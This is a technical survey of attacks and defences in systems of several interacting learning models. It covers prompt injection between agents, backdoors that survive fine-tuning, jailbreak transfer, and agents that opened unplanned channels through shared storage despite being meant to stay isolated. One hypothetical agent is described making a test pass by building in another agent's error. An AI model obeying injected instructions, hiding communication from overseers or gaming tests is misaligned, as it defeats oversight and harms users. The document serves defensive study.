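# Security of multi-learner systems: attacks and defences when several learning models interact

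## Mapping the learners, their connections and the attacker

A multi-learner system is a group of two or more machine-learning models with connections between them, such that an attack on one model, or on an input they share, can affect the others. Each model in it is a learner: its behaviour comes from data or rewards, and in some systems it goes on changing while the system runs. Banks that train one fraud detector together have built such a system. So has a company that trains a small chatbot on the answers of a larger one, and so has a software team whose coding agents hand work to each other. (An agent is a model that takes actions over many steps, such as using tools, writing files or sending messages.)

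The attacks mostly come from adversarial machine learning, the study of how to exploit the fact that models learn from data. With several learners, a defender also has to work out how far each attack can spread from where it starts. That depends on how the learners are connected, and a defender can only protect the connections they have mapped.

### Four basic attacks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a trained model err. For example, a few marks on a stop sign can make a car's vision system classify it as a speed limit sign. Poisoning corrupts what a model learns from, so that it learns what the attacker wants. A spammer might add junk mail labelled "legitimate" to a filter's training set, so that the filter begins to let junk mail through. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. A door camera with a backdoor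 might recognise staff correctly but also admit anyone wearing one particular pair of glasses. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. For example, an assistant summarising a web page might read invisible text telling it to forward the user's emails, and then forward them.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, tie each attack to what the attacker must control. An adversarial example takes control of the data that a finished model receives. Poisoning takes control of some training data, or of the model's parameters. A backdoor in a classifier usually takes both kinds of access, since the attacker plants the trigger during training and has to present it again later. Prompt injection takes only a document, web page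 or other resource that the model will read while running. That is a low bar, and it exists because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. (NIST also uses the term for users who try to override an application's own instructions. Here it means the indirect kind.)

*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, 2026) tested the web-page version on a simple agent. When the agent summarised a page containing an invisible instruction, it changed its behaviour in 90% of 50 trials and adopted a new identity in 98%. A system prompt listing what not to do barely helped, but adding a specific step for how to respond cut the two figures to 4% and 0%. The tests used small or old models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The paper also usefully distinguishes an injection, which typically comes from outside,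 from an infection, which can reach an agent from another agent in the same system.

### Five kinds of connection

The loosest connection is a shared input. For example, five models may read the same invoice and never exchange anything. An attacker who controls the invoice can put an adversarial example or an injected instruction in it without having access to the models. Whether one altered invoice defeats all five depends on how alike the models are.

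Learners that exchange updates during training are much more exposed to each other. In federated learning, each participant trains on its own data and sends the resulting parameter changes to a server, which combines them. An attacker must control one participant or some of its training data, and controlling the participant gives more power. A dishonest bank, for example, can send any numbers it likes, while false records slipped into an honest bank's data affect the update only through the bank's own training procedure. Poisoning and backdoors spread through these updates and can stay in the shared model after the attacker has left. In some reinforcement-learning systems, the learners exchange generated answers instead of parameters, so the attacker must control one contributor's answers.

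A learner can also inherit from another model, either by starting from its weights or by distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher. To corrupt a learner this way, an attacker must control the upstream model or poison its training data. Fine-tuning the downstream model does not reliably remove a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in pre-trained models survived the next user's fine-tuning, and other work in which they survived additional safety training. If the upstream model's weights are public, an attacker can also download them and use them to develop attacks before trying those attacks on the models derived from it.

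Learners in a shared environment affect each other by acting on the same things, such as prices in a market, gaps in traffic or files in a code repository. An attacker must control one actor or one object in that environment. The other learners then respond to the changes that this actor or object causes. Such changes can do damage even without an attacker. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which one coding agent rewrites a billing function and wrongly drops the last day of each period. A second agent, working on the same file, sees its own test fail against the new function and makes the test pass by building the same error into its code, so reverting the first change no longer repairs the software.

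The most obvious connection between agents is the messages and files they exchange. To exploit it, an attacker must control something that one agent reads, and can then pass injected instructions or false facts to other agents, or extract secrets from them. Shared memory extends the attacker's reach. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep their memories in one store under identical key names, usually for convenience, so that a single poisoned entry can enter all of their prompts. A group chat with a common history has the same weakness, but *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that agents that see the same conversation can also check one another.

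These kinds overlap. A comment in a source file is part of the environment for the agent that edits the file and also a message to the next agent that opens it, so the map should show it as both.

### Drawing the map

The software-security organisation OWASP has published a standard guide for this work, the *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025). A step-by-step playbook, *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, has the analyst inventory all components, document the trust boundaries between them and identify all data flows. For a multi-learner system, the analyst also has to record where each model came from and include training among the data flows.

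Larkfield, an invented payments company, trains its fraud model jointly with eleven banks, and each member sends updates to a server that the group runs. Its customer chatbot started as an open-weight base model from one supplier, which Larkfield then trained on the answers of a commercial model from another. Four coding agents (a planner, two programmers and a reviewer) maintain the company's software in one repository. All four run on a newer version of the same commercial model.

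The first step is to list the learners, with the base model and version of each. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), a method for generating graphs of possible attacks on agent applications, builds this list early because it looks up known weaknesses by model version. Larkfield's list is longer than its staff would guess. It has eight entries for the fraud model, the chatbot, the chatbot's base model and teacher, and the four agents, plus entries for the banks' local models. The list also shows that the four agents all use the same model, which is closely related to the chatbot's teacher.

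The next step is to find the paths between learners, which can be done by listing everything each learner reads and writes, in both training and operation. A path exists wherever one learner's output is among another's inputs, and wherever two learners read the same thing or derive from the same model. Gandhi and colleagues record direct links between agents separately from indirect links through shared storage, and mark every agent that connects to the internet.

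The analyst then marks who can write to each path. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) groups the possible writers into developers, operators, users, peer agents, suppliers and the environment, which includes whatever tools and searches return. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists the points where content crosses from one level of trust to another: external content, retrieval, memory, tools, the runtime, other agents, and the registries from which developers fetch components. Some writable paths are easy to miss. For example, in some systems an agent chooses its partners by reading their published self-descriptions, which anyone who can publish an agent can write. When Qiao and colleagues gave two models a choice between a positive and a negative description of a flight-booking agent, the models chose the positive one about 98% of the time.

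The map is more useful if it also shows who could close each path. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, distinguish systems governed by one organisation, systems governed by several under agreed rules, and systems governed by nobody. Larkfield has all three. It can switch off a coding agent today, but it needs the banks' consent to change how the server combines updates, and it has no say over a public package registry.

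| Path at Larkfield | Kind of connection | Who can write to it | What can travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' updates to the fraud model | Exchanged updates | Any member; anyone who can get records into a member's data | Poison, backdoors |
| Base model and teacher's answers to the chatbot | Inheritance | Both suppliers; anyone who can poison their training data | Backdoors, the parents' weaknesses |
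| Payment descriptions, which both the fraud model and the chatbot read | Shared input | Any merchant | Adversarial examples, injected instructions |
| The code repository | Shared environment | The agents, staff, authors of imported code | Faults, malicious code, injected instructions |
| Messages among the coding agents | Messages | The agents, and so anyone whose text they read | Injected instructions, false reports |

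The last entry is the attacker, whom Chu describes by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. Knowledge ranges from black-box, where the attacker sees at most a model's answers, to white-box, where the attacker has everything, including the parameters. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on teams of agents, specifies its attacker well. This attacker knows the agents' roles and tools but nothing about the underlying model, wants to derail tasks or trigger malicious actions, and can inject content, rewrite an agent's system prompt or add a malicious tool.

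Larkfield needs several such statements. A dishonest merchant has only black-box access, controls only the descriptions on its own charges, and wants those charges to pass. A corrupt member bank may want the same thing but is far more dangerous, because it has a copy of the shared fraud model that it can search for blind spots, and it sends an update in every round. When in doubt, it is safer to assume the attacker knows more. Vassilev and colleagues justify white-box analysis for this reason, as a test against the worst case, and they include attackers who know the defences.

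Persistence is the easiest part to leave out, and the literature offers little guidance on it. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of the system under attack and the delay between planting an attack and its effect. Slow attacks on coordination between agents, on supply chains and on governance accounted for 9 of the 144 classifications. One person did the sorting, so the exact count is uncertain.

### Channels that nobody designed

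That table shows only what Larkfield's architects could have taken from their design documents, and it is incomplete. The chatbot files a bug ticket when a customer reports a fault, and the planner agent reads the tickets, so a customer's words can reach the coding agents in two steps. The chatbot also settles disputed payments, and the outcomes become labels for the next round of fraud training. A thief who persuades the chatbot that a stolen-card payment was genuine therefore adds a false label to Larkfield's data. That label affects Larkfield's update, which gives the thief a small influence on the model that eleven banks use. The coding agents also share a package cache and a scratch directory, which somebody set up for speed.

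The usual mistake is to leave out paths like these. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) observes that people often overlook the channel between agents because end users never see it. People also leave out storage because they believe it is a channel only if someone tells the agents to use it as one.

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested that belief in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store that the prompt described as each agent's own scratch space. Two of the agents each had half of one problem. Each could work out one number, and the right answer was the product of the two numbers (or, in a variant, their sum). No prompt mentioned other agents. The experiment was built twice, independently, and both agents reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other.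 When the stores were private and everything else was the same, they never did.

Of nine models, four read one another's entries in nearly every run and two never did. The behaviour could also depend on an ordinary instruction. One model did it in 50 of 50 runs when the prompt advised checking the workspace again before submitting, and in 1 of 50 without that advice. The set-up also made entries easier to find, because the tasks named the missing number and agents tended to save their results under those names.

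In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026), agents without messaging tools exchanged data through a shared folder once the experimenters had left a first message in it, but none tried when the folder was empty. The store in the arithmetic experiment also started empty, but the prompt offered it as a place to keep intermediate work, so the agents had a reason to write in it whether or not they suspected that others were using it. Abrahamsson and colleagues showed that a channel can open even when nobody has told the agents to coordinate or that they share the store, but did not measure whether any agent wrote an entry for another to read.

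Unplanned connections between agents have also formed outside toy laboratory problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents the company meant to keep isolated turned an internal package service into a message board. Redwood Research, which investigated with the evaluator METR, counted about 1,200 agents using it during one week in July 2026.

Even when agents use only permitted channels, they may interact where a designer doesn't expect. Russo examined 33,105 code changes by agents in public repositories and found 42,600 pairs of changes that were open at the same time and touched a common file. Agents had posted only 4,674 messages on changes by others. This nine-to-one ratio is suggestive at best, because a common file only creates an opportunity for a fault to pass from one change to another, and the message count is a lower bound. Still, a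 map showing only messages would have missed most of the places where these agents' work overlapped.

Russo recommends recording three things separately for each connection: whether the agents had permission to use it, whether they used it, and whether they created or repurposed it. A connection missing from the records counts as unknown, not absent. The same caution applies to measurements. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of leaks between agents, monitors seven channels and lists leaks through any other channel as a blind spot.

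So the paths should come from file permissions, network rules and logs as well as from the design documents. Abrahamsson and colleagues advise separating any storage the agents share, giving each agent its own namespace and logging access. Larkfield can give every coding agent a private scratch directory in an afternoon. The package cache is harder to separate because it is meant to be shared. Larkfield can map it as a line between every pair of agents that can write to it, with its use marked "unknown" until someone has read the logs.

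## Measuring how many learners one attack defeats

Larkfield's map shows which learners an attack can reach, but an attack that reaches several learners may defeat only one of them. For example, a dishonest merchant's payment description goes to both the fraud model and the chatbot, but an instruction hidden in it may fool only the chatbot. The four coding agents are a worse case because they all run on the same commercial model, so an injection that fools a programmer has a good chance of also fooling the reviewer that is supposed to catch the result.

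An attack transfers when someone builds it against one model and it succeeds on another. Attackers depend on transfer when they cannot experiment on their target. They develop the attack on a surrogate, a model they can study freely, and then try it on the target. A group of models that share weaknesses because they share data, methods or ancestry is a monoculture, and a single attack may defeat all of them.

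### Why attacks transfer

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) traces the discovery of adversarial transfer to work on image classifiers in 2014 and 2015. In 2023 another team found the same effect in text. The team used open models to produce strings of characters that, when added to a forbidden request, also got commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude to comply. Such inputs, which get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, are called jailbreaks.

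The usual explanation for why one attack can defeat several models is that models trained on similar data for similar goals learn to map inputs to outputs in similar ways, even if their internal workings differ. Gupta and colleagues infer that attacks on the input should transfer between models, but attacks on a model's internal representation should transfer only if the two models' representations happen to align.

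They show why with two artificial networks. One turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and computes its output as w·φ(x). The other rotates those numbers and rotates w to match, so its output is identical. Any altered input therefore does the same damage to both. If the attacker instead adds a disturbance δ directly to the internal numbers, the original network's output changes by w·δ and the rotated network's by w·(Qδ), where Q is the rotation. For a random rotation and the best δ against the original network, the average size of the effect on the rotated network is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the original. With 4,096 internal numbers that is 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to help the target as to harm it. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so this is only an illustration.

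Experiments on real models gave similar results. The team optimised "soft prompts", strings of numbers fed straight into a language model in place of words. These mostly failed on independently developed models but transferred among 13 versions of one small Llama model fine-tuned on different data. The internal representations of those versions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means the same direction), compared with less than 0.05 for unrelated models. Models descended from the same base model can therefore be vulnerable to attacks that would not otherwise spread between them. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) also attributes transfer to similar representations, based on experiments with Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

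Gupta and colleagues used their distinction to explain why two teams had failed to transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models, which read both pictures and text. In many of these models, an adapter translates the picture into the language model's internal numbers. Each adapter does this differently, so an attack through the picture works like an attack on the representation.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, optimised one image on a single open model and tested it on five others. On one set of harmful requests, those five complied 52% of the time, up from 6% without an attack. The attack also reworded the requests, and for one weakly protected model the rewording alone was enough. On the three other models with a comparison, adding the image to the reworded requests raised the success rate from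 10% to 72%, from under 1% to 36%, and from 2% to 30%. The optimised images contained letter-like shapes, which may have affected several models because many vision-language models learn to read text in pictures.

### Building and reading a transfer matrix

To measure how well attacks transfer within a pool of models, a tester collects attacks that have worked against each model and replays them all, unchanged, on every model. The tester records the results in a table with a row and a column for each model, where each cell holds the share of the row model's attacks that succeed on the column model. Rows therefore show how widely attacks developed on a model transfer, and columns show how vulnerable it is to attacks developed on the others. Transfer from one model to another can differ greatly from transfer in the opposite direction, so the tester has to measure both.

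The diagonal entries, where attacks that succeeded against a model are rerun on that same model, should in principle be 100%. They rarely are for language models, because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A transfer rate of 40% is therefore high if the attacks succeed only half the time when rerun on the source model.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, used results from a public competition to fill in such a matrix. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents running on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and operating a computer. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini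 2.5 Pro.

The organisers then took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and reran them on the 13 models and two others. (Four of the 15 could not process images and faced 2,449.) These are some of the rows:

| Attacks that had broken | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% (own attacks rerun) | 44–81% |
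| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that broke strong models also broke weak ones, but the reverse seldom happened. Dziemian and colleagues think an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits something basic in how all these models follow instructions, while simpler tricks are enough against weak models. Selection may also explain part of the pattern, because participants could reuse an attack that had worked on one model against the next. Some of the 44 attacks that broke Opus 4.5 may therefore already have worked on other models.

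The numbers in the top row are also small, and the organisers ran each attack only once per model. The zero in the bottom row is more reliable because it comes from 276 attacks, so the true rate is unlikely to be much above 1%.

A single average success rate for each target can mislead. Opus 4.5 was broken by 2.5% of the whole collection, or about 67 attacks, and at least 22 of those were among the 44 that had broken it before. The average is low largely because most of the attacks were gathered on weaker models. Testing any strong model with attacks gathered on weak ones will make it look more secure than it is for the same reason.

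One participant in the competition wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the agent's task as a simulation with its own controls. They worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The conditions favoured attackers, who could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. The organisers had also asked vendors to turn off their additional filters. The success rates are therefore better read as upper limits for a single attempt than as forecasts for deployed systems.

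### Where transfer is weak

Someone attacking a company like Larkfield would often start with a small open model. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested that approach on 80 pairs of legitimate and malicious tasks in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. Injections they optimised on two open models of about 4 billion parameters did not transfer to GPT-5. Attacking GPT-5 directly worked better. Their best method, in which one model rewrites an injection after seeing how the target responds, succeeded in about 5% of attempts on GPT-5. With four attempts, it succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs. On one of the small models, it succeeded in 45% of attempts.

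Even models from one family may share few weaknesses. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against GPT-5.6-Terra until it succeeded within ten tries in 45% of cases. Against the more robust GPT-5.6-Sol, the trained attacker succeeded in 7.3% of cases within ten tries and 2.9% on the first. This low transfer rate should not reassure defenders much, because the attacker had started at only 6.1% within ten tries against Terra. A similarly low rate can be a starting point for someone with the budget to continue training.

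Other attacks have transferred to GPT-5 easily. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) evolved misleading conversations on an open model and replayed 40 of them on GPT-5, where 28 produced harmful answers. One likely reason for the gap is that a jailbreak only has to make the model write something harmful, while the injections in Hofer and colleagues' tests had to make an agent call particular tools with the right details. Transfer also depends on the surrogate. Among the open models in *ContextualJailbreak*, attacks evolved on stronger models often worked on smaller ones, and the largest model was much less vulnerable to attacks evolved on the others.

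The software around a model can also affect whether an attack transfers. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) studied malicious instructions that wait in an agent's memory until a later session. It tuned attacks on GPT-5-mini and replayed them on GPT-5 with several memory designs. When the agent searched its stored text for relevant passages, the success rate fell only from 80% to 70%. With Mem0, a separate memory system, it fell from 85% to zero, perhaps because attacks need more exact wording to get through that system. A transfer matrix should therefore test complete agents, with the memory and tools they will have when deployed.

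Attackers can compensate for a poor surrogate by using several. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) altered images to make shopping agents ignore price limits. Images built on one open model fooled GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 13% or 16% of the time, depending on which open model was used. Images built on two models together fooled it 41% of the time, and adding two more raised this only to 45%. The attack also succeeded more often on CLIP, a widely used component that turns images into numbers, than on three alternatives (82% compared with 39–52%). Larkfield's list of learners should include such components, since two products from different suppliers may contain the same one.

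### Counting the attacks needed to break a pool

A transfer matrix for five invoice-reading models has 25 cells, but the company that runs them may only want to know how many forged invoices it would take to fool them all. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) defines a score for this. The tester fixes an input, the changes an attacker may make to it, and the share of the models the attacker wants to break, called the coverage. Systemic adversarial robustness is the smallest number of altered versions of the input that together break at least that share, divided by the number of models. A model counts as broken if any one of these versions breaks it.

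Suppose a search on the five invoice readers finds three attacks:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | Broken | Broken | Broken | – | – |
| Attack B | – | – | Broken | Broken | – |
| Attack C | – | – | – | Broken | Broken |

Attacks A and C together break all five models, so the score at full coverage is 2/5, or 0.4. At 60% coverage the attacker needs to break only three models, which A does alone, so the score is 1/5, or 0.2. If instead every attack broke exactly one model, the attacker would need five attacks for the whole pool and three for 60% of it, giving scores of 1 and 0.6. Testing the models one at a time would not reveal this difference, because every model is vulnerable to some attack in both cases.

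Finding the smallest set of attacks is a version of the set-cover problem, for which nobody knows a method that is both exact and fast on every large pool. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a greedy algorithm instead:

1. Search for one altered input that breaks as many of the unbroken models as possible.
2. Record the input and set aside the models it breaks.
3. Repeat on the remaining models until the broken ones reach the chosen coverage.

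If a search defeats no model, the algorithm attacks one of the remaining models alone and drops it from the search if that also fails. On the invoice readers, it would pick A and then C.

The algorithm is guaranteed to use between k and (1 + ln τ / α) × k attacks, where k is the true minimum number of attacks and τ is the number of models to break. The quality of the search is α, meaning that each attack found breaks at least a fraction α of the new models that the best possible attack would have broken. For a pool of 100 models that could be broken with as few as two attacks, the algorithm would use at most 11 with a perfect search (α = 1). For the five invoice readers the limit is 5.2, which is useless because five attacks are always enough if every model is breakable.

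In practice nobody can observe α, and no efficient attack can guarantee a value for it on neural networks in general. But the direction of the error is known. The algorithm may use more attacks than necessary but never fewer, so the real pool is at least as easy to break as estimated. By definition the score is also 1 when no set of attacks reaches the required coverage, so a score of 1 can mean that the models have separate weaknesses, that they are robust, or that the tester's search was poor.

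### What a common teacher does to the score

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained three pools of 20 classifiers. In the least diverse pool, the models differed only in their random starting values. In the middle pool, they also differed in training data and procedure, and in the most diverse pool, they differed in architecture as well. All three pools averaged at least 98% accuracy on ordinary digits, but the most diverse pool had a substantially higher score, and its score stayed higher as the attacker was allowed to make larger changes. Some of the difference may be because its convolutional networks were individually harder to fool.

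They then trained all 20 models in the diverse pool further on 240,000 new digit images labelled by a common teacher, a separate network. As this training continued, the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the pool fell substantially, but the success rate of attacks on individual models barely changed, so a company that tested only individual models would have missed the drop.

The same team repeated this with language models, using reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 and then from Claude Opus as training data. One pool had six models, five of them Qwen models and one a Llama. The other had eight models from five developers. The attacks added strings of text to 100 harmful requests, and an automatic classifier judged the answers. On average, breaking every model took this many attacks, with the score in brackets:

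| Pool | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's text | After further training on Claude Opus's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 (0.54) | 3.07 (0.51) | 1.73 (0.29) |
| Eight models | 5.41 (0.68) | 4.07 (0.51) | 3.82 (0.48) |

By the end, one attack was nearly always enough to break half of the six-model pool. In a third pool of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1's text lowered the score at 85% coverage by 15% and individual robustness by 5%.

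The language-model results are less clear-cut than those on digits. The comparison is between the same models before and after training, and there is no comparison pool whose members had equal amounts of training from different teachers. Some of the fall could therefore come from fine-tuning in general. The six-model pool also started without safety training, so its members may simply have become better at answering requests, including harmful ones. The digits experiment is the better evidence that a shared teacher can align weaknesses without making any one model much weaker. Larkfield's chatbot learned from a relative of the model behind its coding agents, so the company has reason to test them together. (Distillation can pass on other things too, including backdoors.)

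### Shared mistakes and the dispute over monoculture

Ordinary mistakes are easier to collect than attacks, so researchers may look for monoculture there instead. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models, even unrelated ones.

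One pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Suppliers' descriptions may therefore not be enough to show that two models are independent.

Shared mistakes matter most where one model checks another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated less accurate ones because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. For the same reason, Larkfield's reviewer agent could approve faulty code from other agents, even without an attacker.

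Researchers dispute how much of this agreement counts as monoculture. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, the main challenge to the leaderboard study, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement the analyst expects. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. A simple baseline that assumes their errors are unrelated predicts that both will be right or both wrong on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and on the rest each is right 60% of the time, independently of the other. Each still scores 80%, but they now agree on 76% of questions. Under the simple baseline, the extra 8 points would look like dependence, even though they arise only because some questions are harder than others.

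When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline, the measured correlation on versions of the same leaderboards shrank sharply. For some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

That correction can also hide a real monoculture, because the analyst has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the questions in it just look hard. Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests, classifiers built from many decision trees, to predict people's incomes. The forests seemed almost uncorrelated until the team added other kinds of model to the sample. The team therefore advises analysts to include a diverse set of models, decide in advance which causes of agreement the baseline is allowed to account for, and compare several reasonable baselines. They concluded that some monoculture exists on the leaderboard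 with many open models, because models clustered by developer and family, but they could not tell whether it exists on the leaderboard of commercial models.

If one forged invoice fools all five readers, the loss is the same whether they share an ancestor or the invoice was hard to read. The cause matters when the company chooses a remedy, because buying a model from another supplier helps only if the weakness is specific to the current supplier's models. The company could also train the models to have different weaknesses. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on errors more than models from different companies did, but only by about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other. A reviewer from a different company might therefore still share most of the programmers' ordinary mistakes. To find out whether it would also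 share their weakness to attacks, Larkfield can collect injections that have fooled its programmers and replay them on each candidate before buying.

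## Training several learners against a shared attacker

A company can also prepare its models for a shared attack while it trains them. Its options depend on who controls the other models that the attack will reach. A spammer usually writes one template and sends it to many firms that trained their filters independently. A company with five invoice readers owns them all, so it can train them together and combine their answers.

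### Separate learners facing one attack

In *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, Tong, Yu and colleagues (2018) modelled the spammer's situation as a multi-learner Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds after seeing that move. Here n firms move first, each training a linear regression model on the same data. An attacker who can see all n models then creates one set of altered inputs and uses it against every firm.

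Firm i chooses a list of weights θᵢ, and its predictions for the inputs X are Xθᵢ. The true values are y, and a share β of the inputs will arrive in the attacker's altered form, X′. The firm's expected cost is its squared error on altered and unaltered inputs, weighted by how common each kind is:

β‖X′θᵢ − y‖² + (1 − β)‖Xθᵢ − y‖²

The attacker wants every firm to predict z instead of y. Alterations also cost the attacker something (a heavily disguised scam persuades fewer people, for example), and λ sets their price. The attacker therefore minimises:

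Σᵢ‖X′θᵢ − z‖² + λ‖X′ − X‖²

Whatever weights the firms choose, one formula gives the best attack, where I is the identity matrix:

X* = (λX + z Σᵢθᵢᵀ)(λI + Σᵢθᵢθᵢᵀ)⁻¹

Each additional firm increases the attacker's gain from an alteration but not the effort of making it, so more firms justify a larger alteration.

Suppose each firm's filter uses a single feature x to score how legitimate a message is. Every message has x = 1 and a true score of y = 1. The attacker wants a score of z = 2 and alters half of the messages (β = 0.5), and λ is 1. A firm that ignored the attacker would choose a weight of 1, which gives the correct score for every unaltered message. Against one such firm, the attacker raises x to (1 + 2)/(1 + 1) = 1.5, and the filter predicts 1.5. Against four such firms, the attacker raises x to (1 + 8)/(1 + 4) = 1.8, and all four filters predict 1.8.

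The firms would like to choose weights that allow for this response, but the matrix inverse in the formula makes their true cost too complicated to minimise directly. Tong and colleagues replaced it with an upper bound:

‖Xθᵢ − y‖² + (β/λ²)‖z − y‖² Σⱼ(θⱼᵀθᵢ)² + ε

The first term is the ordinary error. The second is a penalty that grows with the size of the firm's weights and their overlap with the other firms' weights. Smaller weights help because the attacker has to change the input more to move the prediction by the same amount. The last term, ε, is a constant and was dropped because it does not affect which weights minimise the bound.

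They proved that the game with these simplified costs has exactly one Nash equilibrium, meaning one set of choices from which no firm can lower its own cost by changing its weights alone. In that equilibrium all firms choose the same weights, and each can find them by minimising:

‖Xθ − y‖² + (β(n + 1)/2λ²)‖z − y‖² (θᵀθ)²

This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. A firm needs to estimate the attacker's strength and the number of other firms, but it does not need to see their models. The penalty grows with n + 1 because changing a firm's weights changes its own term in the sum twice as fast as it changes each of the other n − 1 terms.

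In the spam example, the firms minimise (θ − 1)² + ((n + 1)/4)θ⁴. This gives a weight of 0.68 for one firm and 0.56 for each of four:

| Firms | Attacker's target | Weight | Prediction under attack | Expected cost per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.68 | 1.10 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.56 | 1.36 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

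With a target of 2, the smaller weight halves the cost for four firms, even though each now scores unaltered messages at 0.56 instead of 1. Agreeing on a weight of 0.5 would lower the cost slightly further, to 0.156. The equilibrium weight is higher because each firm ignores the effect of its weights on the others' costs.

The last two rows show that lowering the bound does not guarantee a lower true cost. An attacker with a target of 0 might be trying to get a competitor's honest messages blocked. The penalty contains the square of z − y, so it is the same for targets of 0 and 2, and the firms shrink their weights by the same amount. But smaller weights pull predictions towards 0, which is where this attacker wants them, and the cost rises from 0.32 to 0.38. A firm should therefore check its true cost by putting its final weights into the attack formula, which is easy to compute once the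 weights are fixed.

Tong and colleagues tested five learners on quality scores for 1,599 wines, 506 records of Boston house prices, and maliciousness scores for 6,000 PDF files. The simulated attacker tried to raise wine scores by five standard deviations (up to the maximum of 10), raise house prices by two standard deviations, and lower the scores of malicious files by two standard deviations. The comparison models used ordinary least squares, lasso, or ridge regression. Lasso and ridge shrink weights without taking an attacker into account.

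Under attack, the equilibrium models had lower root-mean-square errors than the other models on the wine data, even when the firms' estimates of β, λ and z were wrong. On the housing data with wrong estimates, they were at least as good as the others whenever there were attacks. Without attacks they could be worse, and lasso beat them on the PDF files. Overestimating the attacker was safer than underestimating it. Lasso and ridge did worse than ordinary least squares on the housing data when attacks were frequent, so shrinking weights by an amount chosen without regard to attacks can increase the error.

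None of the comparison models prepared for an attacker. The experiments are therefore good evidence that preparing for an attacker helps, but weak evidence that a firm gains by taking the other firms into account. A comparison with the same method for a single learner (n = 1) would have tested that.

### Ensembles with different weaknesses

At the equilibrium, all the firms have identical models. These are harder to fool than before, but any attack that fools one fools them all. A single owner can instead try to make several models that differ from each other and combine their answers by vote or average. Such a group is called an ensemble. If three models vote and an attacker fools only one, the other two outvote it.

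The bound in the game contains a measure of shared weakness, θⱼᵀθᵢ, which shows how far an alteration aimed at one linear model also changes the output of another. It is zero when the two models' weight vectors are at right angles. In a deep network, the gradient plays a similar role to the weight vector, because it gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the error fastest.

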